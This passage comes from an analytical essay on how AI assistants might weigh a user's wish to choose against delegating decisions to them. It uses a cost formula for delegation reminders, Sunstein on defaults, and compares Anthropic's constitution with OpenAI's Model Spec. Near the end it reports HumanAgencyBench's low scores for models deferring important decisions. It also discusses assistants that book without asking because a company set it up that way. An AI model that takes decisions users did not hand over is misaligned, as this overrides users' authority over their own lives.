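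That last condition is essential. Mill defended people's liberty to make their own mistakes, but he denied that it included selling oneself into slavery, because the sale would end the liberty that was supposed to justify it. A standing delegation is far milder, but it too can become hard to reverse if she forgets that she gave it or loses the skill to make the choices herself.

This is the reason for asking her to renew it, and the cost of asking limits how often. Suppose a reminder takes $q$ points of effort, she hands over $n$ decisions of a certain kind each year, and there is a chance $r$ each year that she comes to want them back. From then until the next reminder, she loses $L$ points per decision. With a reminder every $T$ years, her average yearly cost is about

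$$\frac{q}{T} + \frac{r\,n\,L\,T}{2}, \quad \text{which is lowest when} \quad T = \sqrt{\frac{2q}{r\,n\,L}}.$$

If a reminder takes away 2 points and she has a 10 per cent chance of changing her mind each year, two holidays a year worth 7 points each to her justify a reminder about every 20 months. Fifty restaurant bookings a year worth 1 point each justify one about every 11 months. These figures are invented and assume that she never raises the matter herself, but the formula shows that a single renewal date for everything would be a mistake.

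The holiday reminder would come after about three bookings. In the earlier example of fading skill, she would still be 4 points better off taking the decision back then, but after eight bookings she would at first be worse off. Where skill fades, it makes more sense to time the reminder by the number of decisions than by months. The reminder should also show her what the assistant has been deciding and one or two options it passed over, because people would probably click through a bare request to renew without thinking, as they do with cookie banners.

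The default matters because many people never change it. Sunstein favours defaults where people want much the same thing, or where the matter is technical and they would rather not think about it. He prefers active choice where people differ, or where whoever sets the default knows little about them or has its own interests. People differ widely in how much they value choosing, and a company that earns commission on bookings has an interest in whether the user or the assistant makes them.

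Often the assistant would need to ask only once, for each kind of decision, whether the user wants to choose or would like the assistant to do it. In the earlier illustration with a gap of 8, knowing what each person wanted added about 2 points per decision on average, so a question that takes 1 point of effort is worth asking even for a single booking. Until the user answers, asking is the safer default for anything that is hard to undo, because people notice at once when an assistant asks too much but may not notice when it decides too much.

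Even this default isn't neutral. A Lawfare article on Anthropic's approach points out that many ethical traditions put family, community or collective harmony before individual autonomy. A user from such a tradition might expect the assistant to consult both her and her parents about a wedding date.

### Reasons to leave it out

A sceptic could say that the wish to choose is a bias, and that developers shouldn't build biases into an objective. Part of the wish clearly is a mistake about results, since overconfidence explained some of the extra betting in *The Control Premium*. The rest might be a habit, because people usually get something they like when they choose for themselves, and so may have learned to want to choose even when it gains them nothing. That would explain why they pay to choose between two equally good lotteries.

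But where a taste comes from doesn't show that it is mistaken. It would count as a bias if people dropped it once they understood what they were giving up for it, or if satisfying it did them no good. The lottery participants saw the price of choosing, and many paid it. It is less clear whether choosing did them any good. Choosing made people somewhat more satisfied with gains but made little difference when the options looked alike to them, so the sceptic's case is stronger for interchangeable batteries than for holidays.

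The double-counting objection is that if people rate their whole experience, their ratings may already include the value of choosing, and adding $d$ would count it twice. Suppose the traveller's own plan is worth 70, her $d$ is 14 and the effort of choosing subtracts 2, so she rates the whole experience at 82. If the assistant's plan is worth 90, she is better off letting it book. An objective that added another 14 to her rating would reach 96, and the assistant would wrongly leave the choice to her.

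The objection is right if ratings measure overall satisfaction, but not if they measure satisfaction with the outcome, which by definition leaves out who decided. Real ratings probably lie somewhere in between. Developers could find out where by using the reward model to score pairs of accounts with the same result but different deciders. If the model already gave the traveller 6 of the 14 points that choosing is worth to her, developers would need to add only 8.

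Someone who agrees with Gustafsson that choice is only a means could also leave $d$ out and measure results over a longer period. The results would then include some of what the traveller loses, such as her skill at planning and her discovery that she wanted to see her sister. This avoids a philosophical assumption, but it would take nearly as much work as estimating $d$, because developers would have to follow people for years.

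### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

Neither company assigns a number to the value of choosing. Askell and colleagues list five things for Claude to consider when helping a user: their immediate desires, deeper goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. Autonomy includes the user's right to make decisions about "things within their own life and purview". If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it their way.

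Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* refers to the user's right to decide, but it lists that right among five considerations Claude is supposed to balance. In structure, this is closer to a term in an objective than to a rule, though the term's weight comes from the model's judgement instead of a formula. The company does use bright lines for some especially high-stakes behaviours in which Claude should never engage. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to care about the user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and they leave it largely to Claude to work out when care becomes paternalism.

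OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. It now rests on five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that closely fits the week in Lisbon. Under it, the model may consider what a user would want on reflection, and may point out that she could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will decide as "a decision the user has already made".

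This is much closer to a rule about who decides, because predicting more accurately doesn't give the model more authority. Mowshowitz also describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution emphasizes character and virtue.

OpenAI's rules leave plenty of room for standing delegation. An earlier version of its *Model Spec*, from October 2025, placed as many instructions as possible at its weakest level of authority, where even the context of a conversation can override them, partly to avoid paternalism. OpenAI has the most authority, followed by the developers who build products on its models and then the users. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that it doesn't want models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative, because it values human autonomy and doesn't want to train them to decide which instructions deserve obedience.

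But developers rank above users in this order. OpenAI added its new guidance on human agency as defaults, and the October 2025 version let developers override user-level defaults. If they can override the new ones too, a travel company could build an assistant that books without asking. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect reasonable product decisions by the businesses that use it. Under both documents, the traveller's right to decide may depend partly on a company that earns money when she books.

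Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe, and the low scores for deferring important decisions in *HumanAgencyBench* show how wide such a gap can be. Both documents still support asking the traveller about Lisbon. They are more likely to differ on how to treat someone who has happily let an assistant make every decision for her for a year. Claude would have to weigh her right to live that way against her long-term flourishing, and might raise the matter without being asked. An OpenAI model would also have a reason to raise it, but if she had told it to stop asking and the guidance on agency is a default that users can override, it would have to follow her instruction.
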